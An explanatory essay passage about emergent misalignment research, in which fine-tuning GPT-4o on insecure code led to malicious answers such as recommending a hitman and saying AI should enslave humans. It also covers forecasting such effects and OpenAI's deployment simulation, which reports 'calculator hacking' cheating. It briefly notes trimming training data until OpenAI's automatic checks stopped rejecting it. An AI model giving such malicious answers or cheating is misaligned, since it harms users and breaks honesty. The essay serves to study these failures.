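
P(premise | bad result) = (0.9 × 0.02) / 0.058 ≈ 0.31

Her confidence should fall from 90% to 31%. A colleague who had given the bad result a 50% chance wasn't relying on the premise and has much less to reconsider.

All this depends on having an accurate record of the 6% forecast. If the researcher tries to recall it after the test, she may well remember a higher number, such as 30%, and then see little reason to question her assumptions. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by telling some participants how a historical event had ended and asking what they would have predicted without knowing.

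Scientists can also preregister a study, which means recording their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration mainly prevents them from picking whichever analysis gives the most impressive result. It also leaves a dated record of what they expected.

### Emergent misalignment

Owain Evans, Jan Betley and their colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It told a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband, and said that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on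 narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

The team ran three comparisons to find out what in the training mattered:

- Models trained on similar tasks with secure code didn't become misaligned.
- Models trained on the same insecure code mostly stayed aligned if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security.
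- Models trained to accept harmful requests accepted them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, and the model hadn't simply lost its habit of refusing. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since an assistant that gives a novice dangerous code without saying so seems malicious. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) added that nothing in the training data rewarded the model for staying aligned elsewhere.

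The failed premise was that narrow training has narrow effects. Many agendas depend on it, because researchers and companies routinely train models on small, specialized datasets. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a case at Anthropic. The company had trained some models to answer every request, however harmful, so it could measure their dangerous capabilities. These models turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies of their own.

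### The survey before publication

After running their experiments but before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental findings, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Some retellings wrongly place the survey before the experiments.

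The survey was useful when others claimed to have expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that collects early reactions, quotes someone who told Evans that broad misalignment was a fairly obvious consequence of training a model to undermine people. Evans answered with the survey, and the critic replied that he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. He may have expected the result, but the survey shows that it wasn't obvious to the field.

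Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had earlier predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. This was correct, but so many outcomes would fit that prediction that he deserves little credit for predicting this one.

The argument came up again when the journal *Nature* reviewed the work. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee found the result unsurprising because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training could remove refusal everywhere. The researchers replied that their models mostly still refused harmful requests and gave malicious answers to harmless ones. The earlier finding may be related, but it is unlikely to have led anyone to predict that a model trained on bad code would praise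 Hitler.

The survey is still modest evidence. Evans calls it a "little survey", and surprise ratings aren't probabilities, so nobody can score them or use them in Bayes' rule. The ratings may also have depended on what else was on the list. More importantly, the people who wrote the list already knew the result. The survey therefore shows that researchers wouldn't have expected the result if someone had described it to them, but not whether any of them would have thought to ask about it.

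### Working out which premise failed

The surprise didn't show which premise was wrong, as the Duhem-Quine problem implies, and the early reactions already included several candidates. Fraser guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice, and that training against one had reversed the other. If so, the effect shouldn't appear in a base model, which has only learned to predict text and has had no such training.

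*On Emergent Misalignment* reports that Claude, when asked, gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model. Betley and colleagues later found that it did. Their figures for base models need careful interpretation, because the models answered every question with code and the researchers therefore had to present each question as part of a programming task. An answer that displays the words "join my cult" on a web page could count as either insecure code or misalignment. Even so, the result makes it very hard to attribute the effect to safety training alone.

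They also tested whether the effect was limited to code. They told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o again became misaligned, most clearly when a question was formatted like the training examples. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to be evil had almost no effect.

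People also disagreed about whether the surprise was good or bad news. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted it and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that models tie different kinds of good behaviour together, and so might stay useful for longer before becoming dangerous. A developer who fine-tunes models could reasonably take it as a warning. The failed prediction gave both a reason to change their minds, but they needed further premises to decide what to do about it.

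### How strong the effect is

The 20% figure comes from eight questions, and Betley's team preregistered 48 others to check that the effect wasn't limited to those eight. A commenter on Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that the rate for GPT-4o was only 5.7% on the preregistered questions. The model trained to accept harmful requests scored 5.2%, so the two models barely differ on this measure. The *Nature* referee noted that every other model in the original work scored around 3% or less.

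The researchers replied that GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions much more often than GPT-4o did. On the original eight questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. The researchers also argued that the exact rate mattered less than the existence of the effect. That is a reasonable defence of the main claim, since a model that occasionally tells people to kill themselves is a serious problem. But anyone predicting how such a model would answer an arbitrary question should probably start from the preregistered figures.

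Turner and colleagues found that a weaker model, an open Qwen model for coding, was misaligned only 6% of the time after training on insecure code, and incoherent 33% of the time. The ordinary chat version didn't become misaligned at all. Evans suspects that weaker models don't fully understand why it's malicious to slip a flaw into a beginner's program. If he is right, researchers who tried the experiment only on small models could have wrongly concluded that narrow training is safe.

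Turner and colleagues got much stronger results by training models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and more than 99% were coherent, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. The same commenter objected that bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than bad code is. One of the researchers replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still far from recommending murder. They disagreed partly about what "broad" means, which the 6% and 40% results don't determine.

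Other critics question the measurements. In the standard test, GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. After incoherent answers are removed, any answer scoring below 30 counts as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Models with similar rates may also misbehave in different ways.

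*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this area, reports a similar test of models trained on unusual but harmless preferences. Of 918 coherent answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. For a model trained on scatological preferences, it was 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had produced a rate of 4%. The critique concludes that misalignment can emerge without malicious data, but the judge may instead be giving low scores to answers that are merely strange. Either way, a rate of about 5% is poor evidence that a model has inferred a malicious intent, though these results don't account for the much higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

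### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament left a more precise record, because they gave probabilities. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%.

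Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Here the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both scores are very poor, and they are close together even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely.

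Since both groups missed in the same direction, they may have shared a premise about how slowly AI would improve at mathematics. A single event can't establish this, because an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. The forecasts also don't show what the premise was. Participants might have underestimated how much computing power companies would buy, how well language models would learn to reason, or how hard anyone would try to win. When forecasters write down their reasons next to each number, later readers can check those reasons.

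The Institute found that people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. The best short-term forecasters didn't agree about the long-term danger, so others can't simply defer to them. Perhaps skill at short-term forecasting doesn't carry over to the distant future. Or perhaps the short-term questions didn't test the premises on which people's long-term views depend, which would fit the low scores that most near-term cruxes received in the Institute's later study. In either case, a good three-year forecasting record is a weak reason to trust someone's unstated assumptions about the next eighty years.

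### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict results like emergent misalignment instead of stumbling on them. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues turned this into a test with more than 5,000 questions. Each question specifies a model, a set of training data and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates how likely the training is to make the misbehaviour significantly more common, and by more than harmless training would. The researchers then check the forecast against models they have trained. The misbehaviour increases by that much in about 22% of the questions.

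Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance. Emergent misalignment had been widely known for more than a year, and the models' training data presumably covered it, but the models still could not reliably predict which data would cause it.

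Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into parts. An AI auditor reads samples of the data, and a simple formula combines four signals:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))

Here α is how often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs, γ is how coherently the data push the model towards it, B is the strongest push towards any of the 16 misbehaviours in the test, and b is how often the model already showed this misbehaviour. The weights w come from earlier runs with weaker models and other datasets. On five stronger models and new data, the method had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134, compared with a Brier score of about 0.17 for always predicting 22%.

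The formula relies almost entirely on B. Knowing how bad a dataset is in its worst respect helps more in predicting whether it will make a model deceptive than knowing whether it contains deception. A forecaster who assumed that narrow training has narrow effects would have relied on γ instead. The weights therefore quantify this assumption, which emergent misalignment had overturned.

The method is some way from being a safeguard. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match how it behaves in conversation. When they removed the training examples the method flagged in a real dataset, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

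### Forecasting a model's behaviour after release

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the share of these replies that contained misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the numbers before looking at the measurements from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

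They preregistered the prediction that these forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The evidence narrowly supported this (p = 0.047), with better forecasts in six of nine categories. They also predicted that the forecasts would beat a much simpler method, which assumes that nothing will change from the previous model, but the evidence didn't support that (p = 0.66).

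Williams and colleagues point out that their method did best in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also predicted well whether these rates would go up or down. This is encouraging, but a developer can't know which categories will change until after the release, so these results don't make up for the failed prediction. Without the preregistration, the 8 out of 11 might easily have become the paper's main finding.

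The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They could investigate the error because the forecast rested on two premises that they could test separately:

- Conversations with the old model resemble conversations with the new one. To test this, they compared the forecast with a second simulation based on GPT-5.4's own conversations.
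- The simulated setting, including the tools the model can use, resembles the real one. To test this, they compared the second simulation with real use.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated setting. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Researchers can rarely trace the errors in a safety forecast to their source this clearly, but they are more likely to succeed if they write down, next to the prediction, the premises it depends on and a way to test each.

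### Questions that nobody asks

Recording a prediction can expose a hidden assumption only if someone thinks to ask the relevant question. No one on Betley's team predicted that a model trained on insecure code would stay aligned, because the question hadn't occurred to them. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls that they had trained the model for another project, to see whether it could tell that it wrote insecure code. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training data, and he kept removing suspicious examples until the data passed. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the misalignment would have been very weak.

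While trying out the model, Betley asked how aligned it was with human values, though he doesn't know why he asked. It rated itself much lower than the original model rated itself. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested requesting a recipe for napalm, which the model refused to give. Then they asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, and eventually got a clearly misaligned answer. The version of that question in the published work gets such answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting no misaligned answers (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

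Williams and colleagues also preregistered a broader hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Behaviour that nobody has imagined can prove such a prediction wrong, provided that whoever checks the conversations recognizes it as misbehaviour. A small research team could do something similar by asking every model it trains the same few hundred unrelated questions and writing down beforehand how many answers it expects to change.
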